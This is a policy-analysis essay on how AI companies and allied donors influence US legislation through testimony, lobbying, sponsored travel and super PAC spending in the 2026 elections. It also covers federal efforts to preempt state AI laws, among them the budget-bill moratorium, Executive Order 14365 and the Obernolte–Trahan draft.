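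Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed about 15 hours of testimony from that hearing and five others that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted short passages by theme and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits, and the second was that nobody can stop its development. The third, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", was that American companies must lead so that AI reflects American values.

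Senators sometimes repeated witnesses' claims without the caveats. Altman said that OpenAI hoped to build tools that could one day help cure cancer, but that its current systems couldn't do so. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal also said that a pause in AI development, which some experts had requested, wasn't going to happen.

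Leach shows that witnesses and senators used similar language, but not that the senators got it from the witnesses. For example, Leach pairs an Nvidia executive's remark that the AI genie was out of the bottle with a similar one by Senator Cory Booker. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so Booker can't have got the idea from that testimony.

Leach says that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but elsewhere gives the number of witnesses as 21. The ten appear to include Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, academics whom Leach also classes as industry and who both favor strong regulation. Others ran companies that sell deepfake-detection tools and could profit from rules that a large AI developer might oppose. Leach coded the passages alone, so nobody has checked whether a second reader would find the same themes.

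### Hiring former officials

A company that hires a former congressional aide gets someone who knows how an office works and whose calls old colleagues will return. Those colleagues find it easier to trust a lobbyist they know, and they may become lobbyists themselves. AI safety groups benefit from such experience too. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, is a former congressman.

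Federal law bars former senators from lobbying Congress for two years and former House members for one. Former senior aides may not lobby their old offices for a year. All of them can still advise colleagues who lobby during that time. D'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen found in *Shadow Lobbyists* that lobbying firms' revenue rose by 10 to 20 percent when former congressional officials joined them without registering as lobbyists.

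Lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office, according to *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012). Former officials often say that clients pay for their knowledge of policy and procedure, but a senator's departure leaves that knowledge intact while removing most of the connection's value. The drop in revenue therefore suggests that clients were also paying for the connection.

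*The Power of K Street*, a summary of an earlier version of the research, puts the loss at $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist's practice. The loss lasted at least three years and was larger when the departing politician had been more senior. Revenue fell immediately after the senator left, so the lobbyist's business was probably not already declining for some other reason. The lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue, though some of that presumably came from connections to other politicians.

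Bertrand and colleagues studied the whole federal lobbying industry, about 37,000 lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. They treated lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to that politician's campaign. When a member of Congress moved to a new committee, connected lobbyists were more likely than others to take up that committee's issues. A lobbyist selling only knowledge of health care would have no reason to follow a member from a health committee to a defense committee.

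Expertise also mattered. Among the lobbyists connected to a given politician, specialists were more likely than others to belong to the opposing party, which suggests that politicians will cross party lines for good information. Specialists and connected lobbyists both earned more than their peers, but the premium for connections was more consistent. When Congress became busy with an issue, the premium for specialists didn't rise, and lobbyists with no particular expertise in the issue began working on it.

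Donations are a rough measure of connection. Of 127 lobbyists with relatives in Congress, only 39 percent had donated to those relatives, so Bertrand and colleagues counted some well-connected people as unconnected. Both studies also measure what clients will pay for, which may differ from what influences a legislator. A client might overpay for a famous name. But a connected lobbyist may be worth the money because legislators trust the information he or she brings, in which case connections and expertise work together.

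### Sponsored travel

A sponsored trip gives companies several days with aides who are otherwise hard to meet for even half an hour. The aides see the technology and can question engineers as well as lobbyists. House ethics rules generally let an organization that employs lobbyists pay only for a one-day event, while a nonprofit that employs none may pay for several days. The House Ethics Committee must approve the trip in advance, and travelers must disclose it afterward.

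In late May 2026 the ITI Institute flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, according to *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026). Over three days the aides took tours, went to dinners and heard briefings from technology executives, including some from Dell, Google and Nvidia. The institute's parent is the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that wants Congress to override state AI laws. The guests included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to Majority Whip Tom Emmer, and the legislative directors of Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who co-chair the House Democrats' AI task force.

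Four days after the aides returned, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft bill that would bar states from enacting new AI regulations for three years. The council praised it, while the watchdog group Public Citizen said it would strip states of their power to respond to real harms.

This sequence is weak evidence that the trip changed the bill, although it looks suspicious. The 269-page draft could not have been written in four days, and the council had wanted preemption long before the trip. The draft would also require large developers to undergo outside safety audits twice a year, whereas Shaw reports that the council and its members had lobbied for voluntary standards.

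The trip is clearer evidence of unequal access. Technology companies got three days with aides whose offices would help decide what happened to AI legislation, and few consumer groups could afford to host anything similar.

The guest list fits more than one theory. Hall and Deardorff would expect companies to court the subcommittee's lawyers if they saw them as allies, because the lawyers' position lets them do more than most aides to move a bill. Lieu, who has described bipartisan disapproval of overriding state laws without replacing them, looks more like someone to persuade. But the companies may have seen Lieu as an ally on the need for a national law.

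### Constituent campaigns organized by companies

Companies can also ask employees, customers or suppliers to contact their representatives. This gives legislators evidence that voters care about a bill, and a chance to respond before an election. Hall and Deardorff predict that the effect will depend on the legislator's existing position. Supporters of the company's position will work harder for it. Opponents probably won't switch, but may put less effort into the fight so that voters have less reason to blame them. Only legislators near the middle are likely to change their votes. A study of votes alone would therefore miss much of the campaign's effect.

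Campaigns that urge the public to contact legislators can backfire if they look manufactured or confirm what legislators already fear. In March 2024 TikTok showed its users a message urging them to call Congress about a bill that would force its Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. Calls flooded House offices, some of them from children. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day, and some lawmakers cited the calls as an example of the influence that worried them.

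### What AI policy experts report

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture regulation in the United States. The experts mostly worried that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favor some goals too heavily over others.

Fifteen of them described agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, the category closest to ordinary lobbying. Ten raised the industry's influence over academic research, and nine raised the way companies manage information. Seven pointed to officials' deference to high-status people in the industry, and seven to influence over the media.

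These numbers show how many experts brought up a channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works. The researchers asked about regulatory capture, so the interviews were likely to produce more examples of industry influence than of industry failure. The interviews also came before the largest fights over state AI laws in 2025 and 2026. They still help identify forms of influence that lobbying reports and meeting records would miss. For example, if a company persuades officials early on that licensing is unrealistic, there may never be a licensing bill to lobby against.

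Wei and colleagues recommend remedies that include building more technical expertise inside government, which would make officials less dependent on companies for analysis. The Office of Technology Assessment advised members of Congress on scientific and technical questions until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

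## Election spending as pressure on legislators

Lobbyists try to influence legislators who are already in office, while super PACs can affect whether those legislators stay there. Super PAC spending can change the law through selection, such as by helping to replace a legislator who favors AI regulation with one who doesn't. It can also work through deterrence, by making sitting legislators afraid that a super PAC will attack them if they sponsor a bill it opposes. Deterrence can affect even legislators whom no super PAC ever targets.

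Election spending selects legislators only if it changes who wins and the winner acts differently on AI from how the loser would have. A super PAC therefore has no selection effect when it backs a candidate who would have won anyway, or when it helps one supporter of regulation defeat another. Deterrence would appear in the conduct of legislators who keep their seats, and it could begin before anyone votes. One way to test for it would be to compare legislators who expect a close primary with those who are retiring, whom a super PAC can't punish. If deterrence works, the first group should sponsor fewer AI bills once the super PAC appears, while the retiring legislators sponsor about as many as before.

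### Fairshake and the crypto laws

The AI industry's donors modeled their election spending on Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies and investors. In early 2024, Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a California congresswoman who ran for the Senate and lost in the primary. It then targeted Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a Democrat seeking reelection who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had criticized the cryptocurrency industry.

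The Ohio campaign angered some of the industry's allies. Ron Conway, an investor and Democratic donor, had given Fairshake $500,000 and was about to meet Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, to seek help with crypto legislation. Just before the meeting, Fairshake bought $12 million of ads for Brown's Republican opponent, according to Moore (2025) in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*. Conway broke with the group in an angry email.

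Fairshake spent about $40 million on the race, and Brown lost. The group announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Brian Armstrong, head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, boasted that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". But Brown could well have lost without Fairshake's spending. Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points that day, and Brown, who did much better than the rest of the Democratic ticket, lost by less than four.

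In July 2025 President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which created federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a steady value against the dollar. The Senate had passed it 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favor. The House approved it the same day as a broader bill on crypto markets, which the industry also wanted.

Brown's defeat can't explain the GENIUS Act's passage. The bill had eight votes more than the 60 it needed, and Republicans would have controlled the Senate, and therefore the Banking Committee, even if Brown had won. Deterrence is a more plausible explanation, because many Democrats who kept their seats voted for the bill. But 71 House Democrats had voted for a crypto bill in May 2024, months before the Ohio ads. Some of them may have noticed what happened to Porter. Others agreed with the bill, and by 2025 a president who had embraced crypto was pressing Congress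 to act. The votes are consistent with deterrence, but these other reasons could also explain them.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a network that OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz helped finance, began in August 2025 with a promised $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that the network said it would support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it believed were slowing the industry.

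Leading the Future took much of its approach directly from the crypto super PAC Fairshake. It combined super PACs with nonprofits that can run issue advertising, and it planned scorecards rating candidates, as a Coinbase-founded group had done for crypto. Moore notes that the two groups also shared staff. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, had spoken for Fairshake since 2023. The other, Zac Moffatt, ran a Republican digital firm. Leading the Future spends on Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and on Republicans through one called American Mission.

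The donors were open about hoping to repeat crypto's 2024 success. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) describes them as drawing on it to fill Congress with allies who favor lighter regulation. Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

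Like Fairshake, Leading the Future doesn't need voters to care about its issue. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad that called Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. Gober won the nomination. His win provides almost no evidence of what Texans think of AI policy, but other candidates could still see who had paid for the ad.

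*The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) argues that the crypto industry's election-spending strategy did not transfer to AI, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would. Crypto's critics never had a comparable super PAC on their side. AI is also unpopular. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. A candidate under attack can campaign on that, though it probably wouldn't help much by itself, since another survey ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters.

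### Public First and Meta

Public First launched a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. The network has a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs: Public First PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans.

Anthropic announced its $20 million gift to the nonprofit in February 2026. Brad Carson, who runs the network, has objected to descriptions of it as an Anthropic tool. He told the Associated Press that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Outsiders can't check this because the nonprofit doesn't publish its donors.

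The super PACs do name their donors. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million from April to June 2026, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million. But the largest reported sum in the network that quarter was the nearly $10 million that its own nonprofit sent to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

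According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic has stipulated that Public First may not spend the company's money on elections. Anthropic's gift could still increase spending on campaign ads. If it pays for policy work that the nonprofit would otherwise have funded from other donations, those donations become available for elections.

Meta faces AI legislation mostly at the state level, and it set up political committees for state races. In August 2025 it announced that it would put tens of millions of dollars into a California super PAC for candidates who favor lighter technology regulation. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend a total of $65 million on state politics, beginning in Texas and Illinois. This money is not included in counts of spending on congressional races.

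### Money given and money spent

Published totals for the AI industry differ by more than $100 million, mostly because some count contributions and others count spending. Campaign Legal Center reports more than $180 million in contributions. By White's count, crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million on the congressional elections. Crypto groups accounted for about $170 million of that, which leaves about $80 million for AI. Sataua, citing White's spending tracker, reports a similar figure of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

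Quoting the $250 million as AI spending therefore triples the actual amount. The $180 million is also not directly comparable with crypto's $170 million, because the first figure counts donations and the second counts expenses.

A donation can go unspent for months, pay for staff or state campaigns, or stay with a nonprofit. By mid-August, AI committees had raised $107 million and spent $55.5 million on federal races, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026). Adding up committees' receipts can also count the same money twice when one committee transfers it to another, as when Leading the Future split $20 million between Think Big and American Mission in the second quarter.

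The networks' own announcements are harder to check. In April, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In June, Michigan Public put Leading the Future's fundraising at more than $75 million. Pledges and gifts to the network's nonprofit might account for some of the gap. A group that wants to frighten legislators also has a reason to announce the largest figure it can defend.

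### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future made its clearest threat in New York, where its first major target was Alex Bores, the assemblyman behind the RAISE Act. Bores, who was running in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, warned that the attacks would discourage other lawmakers from regulating AI. Brown and colleagues report that Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged about $3.5 million to help Bores, citing "OpenAI’s threats to make examples of candidates".

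Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Bores. Public First countered with about $15 million in support of him, and Rogelberg puts the total from all the groups on his side at $19 million. Although the industry had singled Bores out, AI groups spent more than twice as much for him as against him. With other outside groups included, spending on the race passed $40 million, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

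Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who won 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on data-center construction. A week before the election, Carson told the Associated Press that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and said, "We win either way." On election night, Lasher promised not to take cues from either company.

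The campaign therefore failed as a way to select legislators, even though its target, Bores, lost. It's also doubtful that Leading the Future caused the loss, since Lasher was the favorite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Dean Ball, by then OpenAI's incoming head of strategic futures, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to back Bores, according to a news report republished by Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation.

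Some of Bores's allies say the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. His support did rise, but he also benefited from $19 million of friendly spending and months of national news coverage. The attacks helped bring about both. In its statement in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Leading the Future claimed no credit for his defeat and promised to keep supporting candidates who want a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

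### The November 2026 results

By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against Bores. They grew cautious after the primaries, and by late October only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

Crypto and AI super PACs together usually got the winner they wanted in primaries. In *Election results*, White scored their spending in 88 seats and found that they met their goal in 80, missed it in four and had mixed results in four. Their record is worse when measured in dollars, with 28 percent of the money on the losing side, because some of the failures were expensive. For example, crypto groups spent $10.3 million trying to stop Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary, but she now has the seat.

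*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Nearly all the candidates it backed in those seats won, but they were going to win anyway. The spending could still reward an ally or start a relationship with a future committee chair, but it neither changes who is elected nor deters legislators from opposing the group.

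White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reported the morning after the election that the side backed by the crypto and AI industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. The industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of this was crypto money in one race, a special election in Ohio that returned Sherrod Brown to the Senate, so the combined figures mostly reflect crypto spending.

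The AI networks' results in competitive seats were as follows. Amounts are rounded, and some of the money went to the candidate's primary.

| Race | Network | Side it backed | Amount | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, with a pro-data-center super PAC | Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future | Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost |
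| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future | Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000 | Lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida 25th District | Public First | Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First | Rhett Marques (R) | $960,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,000 | Won |
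| Colorado 8th District | Public First | Against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Won |

Party explains the results in this table better than AI policy does. Networks took the Democratic side twice, and that side won both times. Five of the six Republicans the networks supported lost, including two of the three backed by Public First.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterms (Hallas, 2026, *DNC chair says 'big tent' take in midterm sweep could fuel 2028*). The country voted a little over four points more Democratic than public information had suggested (Yglesias, 2026, *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*). Graham lost by 4.4 points and Buckhout by about 3.3. Forecasters had rated these races as close partly because they underestimated Democrats everywhere, so the losses are poor evidence that AI money was useless.

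South Carolina is the most likely place for the money to have done harm. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, made an issue of it and called Graham "Data Center Darline". In the same election, voters across the country sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Nobody has shown how many votes the nickname changed.

### How a 92 percent success rate can mislead

Fairshake's spokesman said the network had backed the winner in 86 of the 93 races it spent on, or about 92 percent. After the 2024 elections, it had claimed a success rate of 91 percent.

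White separated the races by how close they were expected to be. Where Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favorite, it won 74 of 74. In competitive races it won 10 of 18, or 56 percent. (These add up to 84 wins in 92 races, slightly short of Fairshake's count, but the difference is too small to matter here.)

If Fairshake's money had no effect on anyone's vote and it chose its side in the 18 competitive races by flipping a coin, it would expect to win nine of them. Adding wins by the 74 favorites it backed would give it 83 wins in 92 races, or 90 percent. A super PAC with no influence could therefore advertise nearly the same success rate as Fairshake, and could raise it further by giving small sums to more safe incumbents.

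Fairshake's record looks different when measured by dollars instead of races, because it spent about half of its $154.5 million backing candidates who lost. It also lost three of its four competitive general elections, so nearly all its competitive wins came in primaries.

The 56 percent doesn't measure influence either. A super PAC might support a candidate who is behind, and the candidate might gain three points from the spending and still lose. To estimate the effect of the spending, a researcher could compare these races with similar ones where the super PAC didn't spend.

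Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. This claim has the same weakness as Fairshake's, because it credits a national swing to one issue and ignores the network's own defeats. Leading the Future had said in July that it aimed to build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". Its spending on safe seats fits that aim, since candidates who were certain to win can still be reliable allies, but the aim is much more modest than deciding who sits in Congress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

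### Whether losing elections ends deterrence

White argues that much of the crypto groups' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the November defeats have greatly reduced it. This argument is plausible and would also apply to Leading the Future, though a super PAC can lose elections and still frighten legislators.

A legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill has to guess how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an attack, which would lower the odds of reelection by five percentage points. Sponsoring the bill then reduces those odds by half a point on average. If the November results persuade the legislator that an attack would do only two points of damage, the average loss falls to a fifth of a point. That may still be enough for a member who cares only mildly about AI to leave the bill to someone else.

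Brown returned to the Senate only after facing more than $64 million in hostile spending, which few members would want to go through even if they won. Members from safe districts have little to fear in the general election but can lose a primary, where turnout is low and both industries had better records.

Public First's spending pushes against this pressure. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that super PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future signals that it will target anyone who pushes AI regulation without consulting the industry, and Public First signals that such people can expect help. After the Bores race, a legislator could reasonably conclude that if Leading the Future attacks them, Public First will spend more to defend them. But Public First can't afford to spend $15 million on every state legislator with an AI bill, and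 legislators less well known than Bores may doubt that it would help them.

There is some direct evidence that the threat has limits. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, spent months criticizing AI super PACs and still won a state Senate race in June. Axios concluded from this and from Lasher's victory that challenging the industry wasn't proving politically toxic. Congress also declined to override state AI laws in late 2025, when Leading the Future's $100 million was already publicly known.

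However, these cases come from the people least likely to have been deterred. A legislator who quietly decides not to sponsor an AI bill leaves no vote to count and has no reason to tell a reporter. Voting against a bill the industry wants is also easier than spending a year sponsoring one it opposes, because dozens of colleagues cast the same vote and no one is singled out. If the spending does deter legislators, the effect should be most visible in bills that lose their sponsors or never find one, particularly when the potential sponsors face a primary.

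The threat of election spending also depends on whether donors will give again. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the 2026 elections, more than twice what it spent against Bores.

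## Attempts in Congress to block state AI laws

Supporters of preemption have tried to override state AI laws through a budget bill, a defense bill, an executive order and a bipartisan bill on frontier developers. None of these efforts had produced a federal statute by early December 2026, although President Trump, Republican leaders in both chambers and several of the largest technology companies wanted one.

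### The ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which also contained Trump's tax cuts. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 in May 2025. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterward that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no had she known.

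Republicans didn't need any Democratic votes to pass the package in the Senate, because a procedure called budget reconciliation allows a bill to pass by simple majority. But every provision in such a bill has to concern federal spending or revenue, and a ban on state AI laws doesn't obviously do either.

The moratorium would have stopped states and localities from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI, including laws already in force, but not laws that "facilitate" it. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the Center for American Progress, points out that the moratorium's definitions could cover almost any computational tool and that private parties could have sued to enforce it. The House text exempted criminal laws, but the Senate text, by Ted Cruz of Texas, didn't, so it might have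 blocked a Utah law that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. Neither version set federal rules to replace the state ones.

Cruz tried to meet the budget requirement by linking the moratorium to a federal program that pays for broadband networks. The link was nominal in the first Senate version, because the ban applied whether or not a state took the money. After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what reconciliation allows, raised concerns, Cruz tied enforcement more closely to the broadband money. The bill added $500 million to the program, but Alvarez argues that the revised wording probably put the full $42.5 billion at risk.

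After more complaints, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium. Blackburn soon abandoned it, saying it "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass a children's online safety law and a privacy law before stopping states from acting. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, then passed the rest of the package.

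Large AI companies and their trade associations had asked the White House for preemption that spring, when it was collecting comments for its AI Action Plan, and they then lobbied for the moratorium. Their requests came before the moratorium was drafted, which is reasonable evidence that they helped get it written. But conservative policy writers had been promoting the same idea, and some small AI firms had complained about the cost of complying with different state laws. Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium in May, and 17 Republican governors did the same in June. Child-safety groups campaigned against it throughout.

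The 99 to 1 Senate vote to remove the moratorium makes the opposition look larger than it was. Democrats were united against the moratorium and Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so only four Republicans had to join them to remove it. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the moratorium was going to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The vote doesn't show how many of the other Republicans would have accepted a version that was about to pass.

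Alvarez attributes the defeat to bad drafting and the awkward provisions needed to satisfy the budget rules, rather than to nearly all senators opposing a ban. That is probably true of many Republicans. But Blackburn's stated objection was that children would lose state protections with nothing to replace them, and a better broadband clause wouldn't have fixed that.

### The defense bill

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defense authorization bill. Trump publicly endorsed the idea, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, led the push. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz argued for a federal standard that would override state rules, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal.

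Supporters never agreed on one text. The provision that Sacks and others wanted would have halted state efforts to hold companies accountable for harm caused by their AI products. Some proposals would have replaced the state laws with a narrow set of federal standards. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said the White House was looking for something that "preserves states' rights", and that "both sides are kind of dug in".

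The defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so supporters of preemption had to win over some Democrats as well as the Republicans who had objected in the summer. Members of the armed services committees in both chambers also resisted adding an unrelated dispute to a bill they had to finish. Representative Doris Matsui's office (2025) published a letter in which members of Congress told the leaders of both parties that they opposed any moratorium in the bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general also wrote a letter opposing it. On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption.

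Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argues that the industry and its allies asked for too much at the start by seeking a ban on state AI laws without offering a meaningful federal standard. The proposal united opponents who agree on little else, including the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Senator Bernie Sanders, child-safety groups and AI safety advocates. Late in the fight, Nathan Leamer, who runs Leading the Future's nonprofit affiliate, endorsed a federal framework that would have seemed too expansive to the industry six months earlier.

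Transformer also notes that Trump endorsed preemption shortly after Leamer visited the White House. Leamer may have persuaded him, but Trump had already objected to states with "burdensome AI regulations" in his AI Action Plan in July, so the visit may have affected only the timing.

### The executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, nine days after Scalise's concession. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so this one relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions. It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their broadband funding, which Cruz had tried to use as leverage in the Senate.

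The order also asked for a legislative proposal that would not override state child-safety laws. That exception addressed the objection that had lost the moratorium Blackburn's vote. The White House published its framework on March 20, 2026, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

Federal agencies have since tried to partly preempt state AI laws without a statute. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes EPIC's opposition to each of these moves. Colorado had replaced its law in May, before any court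 ruled on the lawsuits against it, so those lawsuits never tested the administration's legal theory.

Six months after the order, states were regulating AI more, though often with narrower bills than before, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026).

### The Obernolte and Trahan draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to cosponsor a preemption bill before persuading Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. She wrote that she decided to act because of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities that Anthropic announced in April 2026. On June 4, they and two more members from each party released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page draft appeared four days after congressional aides returned from their industry-funded trip to Austin.

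The draft offered the companies a three-year override of state laws on AI development in exchange for new federal duties. The duties would fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies would have to:

- publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of property damage;
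- publish safety information before releasing a new frontier model;
- report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029;
- submit to audits by independent organizations that the center licenses.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per day, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) puts it at $1 million per violation.

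Some of these duties came almost word for word from SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thinks the federal version would be much stronger in practice. California's law lets a company comply by publishing a vague plan, whereas the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for these plans. It could also set conflict-of-interest rules for auditors, who under Illinois's law are simply paid by the companies they audit. But Bullock found it unclear what would happen to a developer whose auditor judged its safety measures inadequate.

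### How much state law the draft would have blocked

The draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It exempted laws that apply to everyone, such as fraud laws, as well as rules on how people use a model after its release. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. The office also said the draft would preempt a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Roll Call noted that the bill itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

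Bullock argues that courts would probably go further. The draft defined development to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe to release. Judges interpreting similar phrases in other federal statutes have looked at what a state law does in practice, so that states can't avoid preemption through clever wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do.

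A state law that forbids companies to offer a chatbot that encourages children to harm themselves appears to regulate a product already on the market. But if the only reliable way to comply is to retrain the model, a court could decide that the law regulates development and block it. Bullock thinks some state chatbot laws, such as Idaho's, might have been blocked this way. He is more confident that parts of a Texas law would have been, including its ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

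He would have accepted a bill that displaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk and replaced them with stronger federal ones. He judged that the draft as written would do more harm than good, mostly because it would also block any laws states might need to pass between 2027 and 2029.

### Who opposed the draft

The draft divided the industry. The trade association that had paid for the Austin trip praised it, but NetChoice objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and warned that auditors could expose trade secrets. The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

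The presidents of two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants, jointly rejected the draft with a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry. Public Citizen objected that the safety duties would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them.

Safety groups opposed the draft even though it offered much of what they wanted. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action supported independent audits but said the bill protected too little to justify overriding the states. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake", and a few days before the draft came out, his group began running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose preemption. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) had already published a coalition letter in May that listed a Massachusetts law against deepfake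 pornography among the laws preemption could threaten.

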